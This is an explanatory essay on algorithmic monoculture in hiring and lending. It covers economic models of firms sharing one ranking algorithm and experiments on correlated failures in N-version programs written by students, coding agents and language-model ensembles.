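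Employers don't all need different algorithms. Jain and colleagues value variety in components, criteria, procedures and decision-makers only if it opens opportunities to different kinds of people. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. That society has no severe bottleneck. But a severe bottleneck would remain if ten vendors' models all accepted the same few people.

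*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that outcome in some markets. Many different models can be equally accurate at predicting, for example, who will repay a loan, yet all of them may rate some of the same qualified people as risky. If lenders always choose the lowest-risk applicants, they will keep rejecting those people even when they use different models.

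### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. They consider an extreme case in which one algorithm ranks all candidates and does all the hiring. Suppose two firms have one job each and both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. The first firm hires A. The second also prefers A, but A is taken, so it hires B, whom the first firm passed over. C gets no job, but one person would have been left out even if the firms had used different algorithms, because there are three candidates and only two jobs.

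They also argue that passing an initial screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. If so, the pymetrics figures could improve greatly without more people finding work. The people who get the jobs could still change, which is the main subject of economic models of monoculture and of a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that different algorithms can shut out a whole racial or religious group without sharing a bias against it. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety are to share the same bias. But with 100 candidates and 90 one-job firms, a shared algorithm leaves a given ten people jobless only if it ranks them at the bottom. Different algorithms can exclude people who rank much higher. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing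 about the algorithms, a given group of ten is equally likely to lose out under either system. A shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and different algorithms are riskier if none has.

The argument about the number of people excluded is convincing where places are limited, but it doesn't apply to many of the cases Toups and colleagues studied. Correctly diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent another from being correctly diagnosed. If two models miss the same melanoma, no other patient benefits, so shared errors do increase the number of people whom nobody helps. Lending is probably somewhere in between, because a bank that considers more applicants creditworthy may lend more.

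Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people lose every time. Suppose that 100 people compete for 90 one-year jobs every year for five years. If the ranking of candidates never changes, the same ten people are out of work for all five years. If chance picks a new ten each year, about 41 people are out of work at some point, but there is about a 0.1% chance that anyone is out of work the whole time. The total is 50 years of unemployment either way. But as Bommasani and colleagues note, long unemployment can damage people's health and finances and make employers less likely to interview them.

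Hedden and Raghavan reply that polyculture need not rotate unemployment in this way. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire C and A, and B is jobless again. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have given a job to the person who missed out the year before. So new information or randomness can rotate unemployment, but using several algorithms may not. This seems right, and it is compatible with the critics' proposed remedies. Creel and Hellman suggest randomness, and the single algorithm that Jain and colleagues imagine excludes different people each year.

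Hedden and Raghavan are less persuasive about chances. Some philosophers hold that fairness requires giving each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Suppose two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin, so Hedden and Raghavan conclude that an algorithm that leaves nothing to chance could still be fairer. That works for one job, but Creel and Hellman's complaint is about repeated decisions. Over ten jobs, the weaker candidate's fair share would be one, and an algorithm that always picks the stronger candidate gives them none.

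Monoculture may also make discrimination easier to find. In the pymetrics study, the researchers could run 495 models on the same people only because one company held all the models. Even with the records in one place, they saw the adverse impact only when they looked at each position separately.

### What applicants can do about it

Another worry about monoculture is that it gives people too little control over their prospects. Under polyculture, someone who fails at one firm can improve their application and try the next. If every firm relies on the same assessment of them, that effort is wasted. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible shared algorithm would consider things people can change, such as their education. They add that polyculture tends to reward people who submit more applications, who tend to be wealthier.

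The opposite worry is that monoculture makes it too easy to game the system (to raise one's score without getting better at the job), because everyone has only one algorithm to study. With many algorithms, a trick that works on one may fail on the rest, while real improvement should help a little with all of them. But an applicant who needs only one job may still do best by tricking one employer, so polyculture does not remove the temptation to game the system. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single score averaged over many algorithms might reduce that temptation.

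They use American college admissions to show that the effect on people's control can differ from one person to another. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half accept only the ACT, a rival entrance exam. A student with time to prepare for both can enter two smaller competitions, while a student who can prepare for only one is limited to half the colleges. If every college starts to accept either exam, the student who prepared for one can apply to all of them, and the student who prepared for both loses an advantage.

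This is a good reason not to assume that more algorithms mean more freedom. But Hedden and Raghavan also dismiss as a caricature the assessment that follows people everywhere, and pymetrics came fairly close to it. Its models weighed applicants' game results differently, and employers could also consider other things. Still, a new qualification could not change those results, and an applicant who had played badly had to wait up to 330 days to play again, no matter how many pymetrics clients they applied to in the meantime.

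## Economic models of everyone using the same algorithm

An employer choosing a hiring algorithm thinks about its own vacancies and usually wants the most accurate algorithm it can get. Kleinberg and Raghavan used an economic model to show that these separate choices may not add up to good hiring overall. Two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, and still both hire worse people than if neither had switched. This can happen without the sudden shared failure that one might expect from the comparison with crops.

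### Two firms and three candidates

In their model, two firms have one job each. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list. A firm can rank the candidates by human judgment, with mistakes independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list.

Suppose that candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, multiplies a ranking's probability by a number q for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. A lower q means a more accurate ranking. If q is 0.5 for human judgment, the correct order ABC is twice as likely as ACB, which has one pair wrong, and eight times as likely as CBA, which has all three wrong.

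Across the six possible orders, a human ranking puts A first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. The firm that hires first expects a candidate worth 2 × 4/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 1.429. The firm that hires second expects 0.667 if A has been hired, 1.524 if B has and 1.667 if C has, which averages 1.054 when weighted by the probabilities above. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so each expects (1.429 + 1.054)/2 = 1.241.

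Now let the vendor's algorithm have a q of 0.46. The same arithmetic gives the value that a firm can expect in each situation:

| | Other firm uses human judgment | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses human judgment | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with 1.236 instead of 1.241. A firm that went back to human judgment while the other kept the algorithm would get only 1.229.

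When both firms switch to the algorithm, the expected value for the firm that hires first rises by 0.043, from 1.429 to 1.472. But the other firm loses 0.054, because it now has to take the next name on the same list, which is worth exactly 1 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random. With its own human ranking, it would have had a separate chance to catch the error when the list ranked A too low.

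The firms' combined total is highest, at 2.505, if one uses the algorithm and the other uses human judgment. It is 2.483 if both use human judgment and 2.472 if both use the algorithm. The algorithm therefore benefits the firms as a pair only if exactly one of them uses it, but the firm using human judgment would always want to switch.

The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it occurs only within a narrow range of the algorithm's accuracy. Human judgment puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. If the algorithm does so less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose competitor uses it prefers human judgment, so the two methods can coexist. If it does so between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, both firms adopt it and lose, and above that range both adopt it and gain.

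### When the result holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any number of candidates with any values. However accurate human judgment is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, although their hires would be worth more in total if both used human judgment. The theorem holds if rankings improve smoothly as accuracy rises and eventually become perfect, and if two further conditions are met.

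One condition, a "preference for the first position", requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that ranking. This makes a fresh ranking more useful than the next name on a ranking that has already been used. The other condition, a "preference for weaker competition", requires that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates available.

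The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as human judgment and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers an independent human ranking. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between (the 59.3% mark in the example), the firm does equally well with either. But if it uses human judgment, it would do better still if its competitor did too, because of the preference for weaker competition. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, though both are still worse off than if neither used it.

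Whether the two conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates ranked by true value plus a random error, if the errors follow either a bell curve or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. But with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing makes no difference. That model fills each place on the list by a new random draw from the remaining candidates, so the next name on a shared list is, on average, as good as the top remaining name on an independent one.

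The theorem shows that monoculture can lower the quality of hiring, but not that it usually does. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one with bell-curve errors, sharing the algorithm lowers the value of the firms' hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the value each firm gets falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Losses can be much larger when a bad hire costs more than they produce, and can even turn a total gain into a loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss would be hard to notice, since no single event would draw attention to it.

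*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies the worst case in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. The "price of anarchy" is the best achievable total welfare divided by the total when everyone acts in their own interest. According to Hedden and Raghavan, it is at most two when firms can choose among several ranking methods, some shared and some independent. This means up to half of the possible welfare could be lost, but they add that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

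### A market with many firms

With only two firms, an independent opinion gives an overlooked candidate one more chance. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, where applicants can choose between offers. Each applicant has a true value v, which firms can't observe, so they rely on an estimate equal to v plus a random error. The error is the same for every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer.

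The outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they ended up with. In this model, stability requires every firm to have the same cutoff and make an offer to everyone whose estimate is above it. Applicants then take the offer they like best. So an applicant gets a job under monoculture if

v + X > cutoff,

where X is the one shared error, and under polyculture if

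v + the largest of X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ > cutoff,

where m is the number of firms. Applicants have more chances to score well under polyculture, so the cutoff has to be higher to fill the same number of jobs.

One of Peng and Garg's simulated markets has 25 firms and enough jobs for half of the applicants. Applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an estimate can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. The table shows what the two formulas imply for a very large market of this kind.

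| | Monoculture | Polyculture |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Average true value of those hired (0.75 is the maximum) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Applicants who get their first choice | 50% | 14% |
| Applicant with a true value of 0.9: gets a job | 90% | almost 100% |
| The same applicant: gets their first choice | 90% | 44% |
| Applicant with a true value of 0.3: gets a job | 30% | 0% |

Polyculture picks almost exactly the right people, although each firm's judgment is poor and the firms share no information. With 25 independent estimates, nearly everyone has at least one that is close to 0.5 too high. Almost everyone's highest estimate is therefore too high by about the same amount, so these estimates rank people in roughly the right order. Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 100% for everyone who deserves one and 0% for everyone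 else. Adding firms does not improve monoculture, because each person still has only one estimate. With enough firms, polyculture picks better people even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

This result is far stronger than Kleinberg and Raghavan's, but it requires the chance of an error to fall faster than exponentially as the error gets larger. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result by Peng and Garg for heavy-tailed errors, where enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to meet this condition. The highest of many estimates then reflects an unusually large error more than the applicant's quality, and with enough firms, polyculture becomes no better than hiring at random. The stronger result also requires firms' errors to be independent, which the errors of real language models are not.

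Applicants have reason to see monoculture differently. Anyone whose shared estimate is above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm they applied to, so they can take their first choice. Under polyculture, people often get only one or two offers and may have to settle for a job they want less. Hedden and Raghavan add that applicants with many offers may also be able to bargain for higher pay. Under monoculture, the applicant with a true value of 0.9 has a 90% chance of getting their first choice and a 10% chance of getting no job. Under polyculture, they are almost certain to get a job, but it will probably not be their first choice. Which is better for them depends on how badly they need a job.

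The number of applications people send also matters. In this model, an extra application adds nothing under monoculture, because the next firm has the same estimate of the applicant, but under polyculture it is another chance at a lucky estimate. This favours wealthier applicants and also hurts the firms, since a weaker applicant with 20 applications can beat a stronger one with three. So polyculture picks the best people only if applicants send similar numbers of applications. Peng and Garg checked their main findings in simulations where applicants tended to want the same firms. Polyculture still selected better people, and monoculture still gave applicants firms they preferred, but fewer people got their first choice under either system.

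The model assumes that every job gets filled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption by having all firms choose at the same time whom to interview, with no second round. If two firms use the same ranking and can each interview only one person, both may interview the same candidate, leaving one job empty. Firms have to anticipate this crowding and sometimes pass over the top-ranked candidate. In such a market, monoculture can reduce the number of people hired as well as change who gets hired.

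### Choosing a less accurate but different model

In the two-firm example, a firm sometimes does better with a less accurate ranking because its competitor isn't using it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) applies the same idea to companies that use AI to produce content such as articles or pictures, where similar products compete for the same customers.

Suppose two producers can each make one of two items. The first item is worth 3 and the second is worth 2, and producers who make the same item split its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the first item. If both make it, they get 1.5 each and nobody makes the second item. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan, each makes the first item with probability 4/5. Their combined total then averages 3.6, compared with 3 if both always made the first item. It would average 3.8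 if each made the first item with probability 3/5. Competition therefore makes the producers more varied, but less varied than would be best for them together. Raghavan proves that this holds generally, and that the best achievable total is never more than twice the equilibrium total.

To test the theory, Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a country that starts with C. Players who gave the same valid answer split the point. With only one player, Llama 3.1 was the best choice, because 92% of its answers were valid, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. But in games with more players (up to 15), most players given a choice between the two chose Phi 3.5, which had a larger stock of valid answers. Raising the temperature made Llama 3.1's answers more varied, but much of the added variety came from wrong answers.

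When all players used the same model, Llama 3.2 did worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, yet in large enough games a few players did best by choosing Llama 3.2. A second experiment, in which four image generators produced app icons, had a similar result. One generator's icons were closest to the originals on average, but players still used the others because each of them was closest on some icons.

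Raghavan also tried ten other prompts, some of which asked for answers that nobody else would think of. Changing the prompt altered the ranking of answers much less than changing the model did. For a user who wants to stand out, switching models is therefore probably more effective than rewording the request.

Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. This seems too optimistic as a general claim, because it requires users to notice that they are duplicating each other and to lose something by it. When every firm wrongly rejects the same job applicant, no single firm loses enough to look for a new algorithm. It also matters who makes the choice. In Raghavan's experiments, the players choose the model and temperature that give them the highest score. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which studies freight markets run through language models,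 cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which the models themselves were the players. People gave more varied answers when the game rewarded being different, but the models' answers stayed about as similar as before. In the freight market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules and not on which models took part.

### A test with real CVs

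Kim and colleagues tested several of these predictions using CV ratings from their 20 language models. They compared five ways for firms to rank applicants: all using the same model, each using a random model from the same company, each using one of the newest models from five companies, each using a random model from the full set, and each ranking applicants at random.

In one simulation, firms filling the same job each interviewed the top quarter of their own ranking of applicants. If every firm uses the same model, they all interview the same quarter, so 75% of applicants get no interview however many firms there are. When 20 firms used varied models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Using models from only one company, or only the newest models, excluded somewhat more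 applicants than using randomly chosen models, but far fewer than using a single shared model.

The gap between 20% and 0.3% shows how much the models' rankings overlap, but not how much of that overlap comes from shared errors. Twenty perfect models would exclude 75% of applicants, and so would twenty copies of a bad model.

Other simulations, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that had one job each, let applicants choose between offers, as in Peng and Garg's model. Kim and colleagues used the smaller set of CVs they had rated by hand to see which system found the best people. Among the systems that used language models, a single shared model was worst for firms, as the theory predicts. The newest models did best, even though their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety here.

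This result doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Raghavan, whose trap arises only when the shared algorithm is slightly better than the alternatives. The simulation picked its shared model at random from the 20 and could have picked a weak one. It therefore doesn't show how firms would do if they all used the best model available, which is the case that matters most for their argument.

The predictions about applicants also held. Those who found a job got the ones they liked best, on average, when all firms used a single model, and the ones they liked least when firms ranked applicants at random. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of finding a job under a single model, but multiplied it by about seven under random rankings. In Peng and Garg's theory, extra applications should make no difference under monoculture. They probably helped here because the market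 was small. Each firm had only one job, and some firms happened to attract stronger competition than others, so it helped to apply to several.

### Packing many algorithms into one

Polyculture does well in these models because the firms collectively have more information than one algorithm does. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture could have that information too. Someone could combine all the firms' algorithms into an ensemble, a single algorithm that takes every algorithm's score into account, and every firm could use it. The ensemble could do at least as well as polyculture, because it could compute whom each firm would have hired under polyculture and recommend those people.

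An ensemble can often do better than polyculture because it uses all of the firms' estimates in every decision, while under polyculture each firm uses only its own. In Peng and Garg's market, applicants are in effect judged by their highest score, but the average score is a better guide if errors follow a bell curve. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, with errors half as large as the typical differences between candidates. Whether firms hired one after another or all at once, the ensemble chose the best people, polyculture came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind.

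Hedden and Raghavan also apply the argument to learning over time. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they may abandon it and never find out they were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in the long run, this is more likely when everyone shares one record than when several groups keep separate ones. If each of three groups independently had a 10% chance of settling on the worse option, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. In all other cases, anyone who could see all the records could tell which option was better.

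They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but using an ensemble mostly overcomes it in hiring. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate algorithms hired better people and learned more about who was good than firms sharing an ordinary algorithm. Firms sharing an ensemble that pooled their initial information hired better people than either group, and learned about as much as the firms with separate algorithms. Firms that share a ranking cannot all hire the top candidate, so they have to try people further down.

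The argument is sound within its limits, and it shows that the number of algorithms in use is a poor measure of how much independent judgment a market contains. But it has at least three weaknesses in practice.

Combining algorithms does not remove a flaw they share. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging ten estimates reduces this to 0.16. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65, probably inflated, between the errors of models from different companies when rating CVs. If the simulated errors were that correlated, averaging would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.41. Shared flaws also weaken polyculture, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, so this limit alone is no reason to prefer separate algorithms.

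A better reason to prefer polyculture to a shared ensemble is that most, but not all, of the algorithms may have the same flaw. Suppose nine out of ten algorithms deduct one point for a career break. Under polyculture, someone who took a break can still get a fair assessment from the firm that uses the tenth. If every firm instead uses an ensemble that averages the ten scores, that person loses 0.9 points everywhere. Using the highest score would protect them, but it would also let through anyone whom a single algorithm had badly overrated.

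An ensemble that everyone uses is also a single point of control. Whoever runs it decides how much weight each algorithm gets, a step that ten separate systems don't have. A mistake in that step affects every firm at once, however varied the algorithms are. The simulations assume that someone combines the scores sensibly and nothing breaks. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, when discussing exploration, that no social planner can simply choose the right algorithm for everyone.

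Finally, firms may not pool their information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, because one firm might use a personality test and another might look at social media, and collecting both for every applicant could cost more than it is worth. An ensemble of hiring managers' judgments would need every manager's opinion of every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

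Firms also have a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the harm from monoculture, because a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But the firm loses this advantage once it contributes the information to the ensemble, because every other firm can then find the same people. The incentive to look for independent information therefore also discourages firms from sharing it, unless someone pays them enough to make up for the loss.

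## What is gained by combining different models

An ensemble is more reliable than its members only if they fail on different cases. Long before anyone combined language models, software engineers tested whether separately written programs do so. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write programs for the same specification. A computer runs every program on the same input and takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

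The expected benefit was very large, because if failures were independent, a majority of the programs would almost never fail together. Some advocates argued that each program could therefore be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programmers

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same part of an anti-missile system without discussing it with one another. The program takes simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and works out whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight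 and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programmers from two universities didn't help, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both.

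About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One program failed 231 times because of this, including on all 37 inputs where another program failed for the same reason. Knight and Leveson suspected that students made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When asked which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave strikingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected in an earlier experiment.

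The extra programs were still worth having. If a team of three fails whenever at least two members fail, the published counts imply that an average team would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the team would have failed on about one. So voting reduced failures 19-fold, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a reduction of more than 600-fold.

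### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Imagine every programmer who might have taken the job, and let h(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Choose two of these programmers at random. On that input, both programs fail with probability h(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

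chance that both fail = average of h² = p² + variance of h,

where p is the average failure rate of a single program. Independence would give just p². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any differences in difficulty make the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins together. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely on each toss, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

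The effect is much greater when failures are rare. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures at all, and the hardest inputs defeat 10% of programs. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Taking the majority vote of five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. To fail less than once in a billion inputs, a designer would need seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

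Adding a pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right on an input that fewer than half of programs fail on, and more likely to be wrong on one that more than half fail on. Suppose 60% of programs fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.6% of inputs on average, but a very large vote fails on the whole 1%. When a system receives both kinds of input, there can be a best number of programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples it was seven, and adding more made the system worse, though still better than one program.

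In the students' experiment, no more than 8 of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so the correct programs could always outvote the others. Voting can help much less with language models. On the questions that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, no way of counting votes could have helped.

### When programmers use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same pool of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs produced by different methods, each of which may find different inputs hard. For one program written with method A and one with method B,

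chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of h_A and h_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose programs written with method A fail on 15% of geometry inputs and 5% of logic inputs, programs written with method B fail on 5% of geometry inputs and 15% of logic inputs, and the two kinds of input are equally common. Every program then fails on 10% of inputs overall. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on 1% of inputs. Two programs written with method A fail together on 1.25%, while a method A program and a method B program fail together on only 0.75%.

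Mixing methods is never worse, on average, than choosing one of the two at random and using it for both programs. Mixing reduces joint failures by half the average of (h_A − h_B)², which can't be negative. But a mixed pair can still be worse than two programs written with the better method. The formula also doesn't show which methods fail on different inputs, and two methods that look very different to an engineer may still have trouble with the same ones.

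### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the old anti-missile specification to 23 models from several companies, using five coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

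Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible teams of three and had each team decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team, and 68% of the teams never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

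The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the number expected by chance, compared with ten times for the students. This doesn't mean that the agents' errors were more independent, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, which greatly increased the expected number. Among the Pascal programs alone, fewer than 3 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

There were also 419 joint failures in Python and 419 in Rust, and the most failures that any team of three had was 419. Together, the published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The main cause was that two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a triangle with one very wide angle, that circle is too big. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several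 coding tools.

A team of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members have this fault, which is true of 31% of the teams. By this calculation, the fault accounts for about 157 of an average program's 387 failures and nearly all of an average team's 131. Voting therefore eliminated almost all the failures from other causes but only a sixth of those from this fault.

Much of the improvement therefore also came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, the average would have been 123 failures instead of about 173. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their evidence that voting protects against an unusually bad program is strong, but voting gave only slight protection against a common misconception. Adding more programs to the vote would help only slowly, because 37.5%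 of programs shared the fault. A team of five would have a 27% chance of having the fault in most of its programs.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for another fault, where two ways of measuring an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results once the program rounds. The mistake about circles looks more like bad geometry, which is how Knight and Leveson explained the students' shared error about angles. The experiment also used only one small problem, whose specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen it during training.

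### Twelve models on 224 problems

A broader test gives a better idea of the usual gain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers had left out problems that were trivial or impossible for most models, and discarded any program that failed three basic tests.

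To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, they calculated

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability with independent failures − average reliability of one program).

Reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, averaged 0.88 for one program and 0.91 for a vote of five. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that five independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. Effectiveness barely changed between three programs and five.

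When one model wrote all five programs, effectiveness fell to 0.24. It fell only to 0.37 when all five used the same language, and to 0.42 when all five used the same style of prompt. Someone who wants programs that fail in different ways would therefore do best to change the model first. Asking the same model for an unconventional solution, as one of the prompts did, made almost no difference.

Despite the benefit of combining models, single-model teams had higher raw reliability than mixed teams (0.94 versus 0.91). This is mostly because strong models wrote more of the programs that survived the basic tests, so they also supplied more of the single-model teams.

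The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them wrongly relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. These programs would look varied on a test suite, but a new input could expose the same mistake in many of them.

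Failures also became more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a designer is most likely to want a backup. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some of this overlap probably occurs because the inputs are hard, since the independence baseline treats all tests of the same kind as equally difficult.

### Choosing a team without an answer key

The choice of models made a large difference in that study. Three programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effectiveness of 0.59, while voting with five programs from one pair of weak models made results worse. Finding a good pair this way requires problems with known answers. Tieman and Markou developed a compression-based measure that doesn't need them, and also tested whether choosing models by this measure leads to better teams.

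The measure starts with two models' answers to the same open-ended prompt. A compression program shrinks each answer separately and then shrinks the two joined together. If the second answer repeats patterns from the first, the joined file will be only slightly larger than one answer alone. The distance between them is

(size of joined file − size of smaller file) / size of larger file,

with all sizes measured after compression. If the answers shrink to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 together, the distance is 900/1,200 = 0.75. Identical answers give a distance close to 0, and answers with no shared patterns give a distance close to 1.

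This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they use. To correct for that, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of each answer 20 times, which preserves length and characters but destroys order, and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones across all 703 pairs of models, then subtracted the predicted values from the real ones. A pair's score is the average of these differences over 100 prompts. A high score means that the two models organise their answers more differently than length and characters would suggest.

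The correction turned out to be essential. Without it, models whose answers were further apart actually shared slightly more errors.

Tieman and Markou then considered all 501,942 possible teams of five from their 38 models and picked the 200 whose members differed most by this measure. They compared these with random teams of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks, using questions unrelated to the original prompts. When each team answered by majority vote, the chosen teams gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than the random teams (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). They also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4, compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had three votes.

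Part of the benefit therefore comes from wrong majorities turning into no majority, which helps only if the system can do something sensible when it has no answer. Requiring four votes out of five made the chosen teams answer fewer questions but didn't make them more accurate when they did answer. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning also reduced wrong answers, but by less. All these comparisons are between teams of five, so they don't show that the chosen teams would beat the best single model.

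### Limits on training for different errors

A developer could also try to train several models that rarely fail together, instead of choosing among existing ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that this approach has limits when all the models learn from the same dataset.

Their proof uses a large set of cases, exactly one of which should get a "yes". If that case is missing from the data, the models train only on examples of "no". An accurate model can accept only a few cases, because accepting more would cause too many mistakes. Even several such models together accept only a small share of the cases missing from the data, so they will probably all reject the one they should accept. As with the rare group of applicants described earlier, the only remedy is more data. Each tenfold reduction in the chance of missing the case takes the same number of extra records, however many models the developer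 trains.

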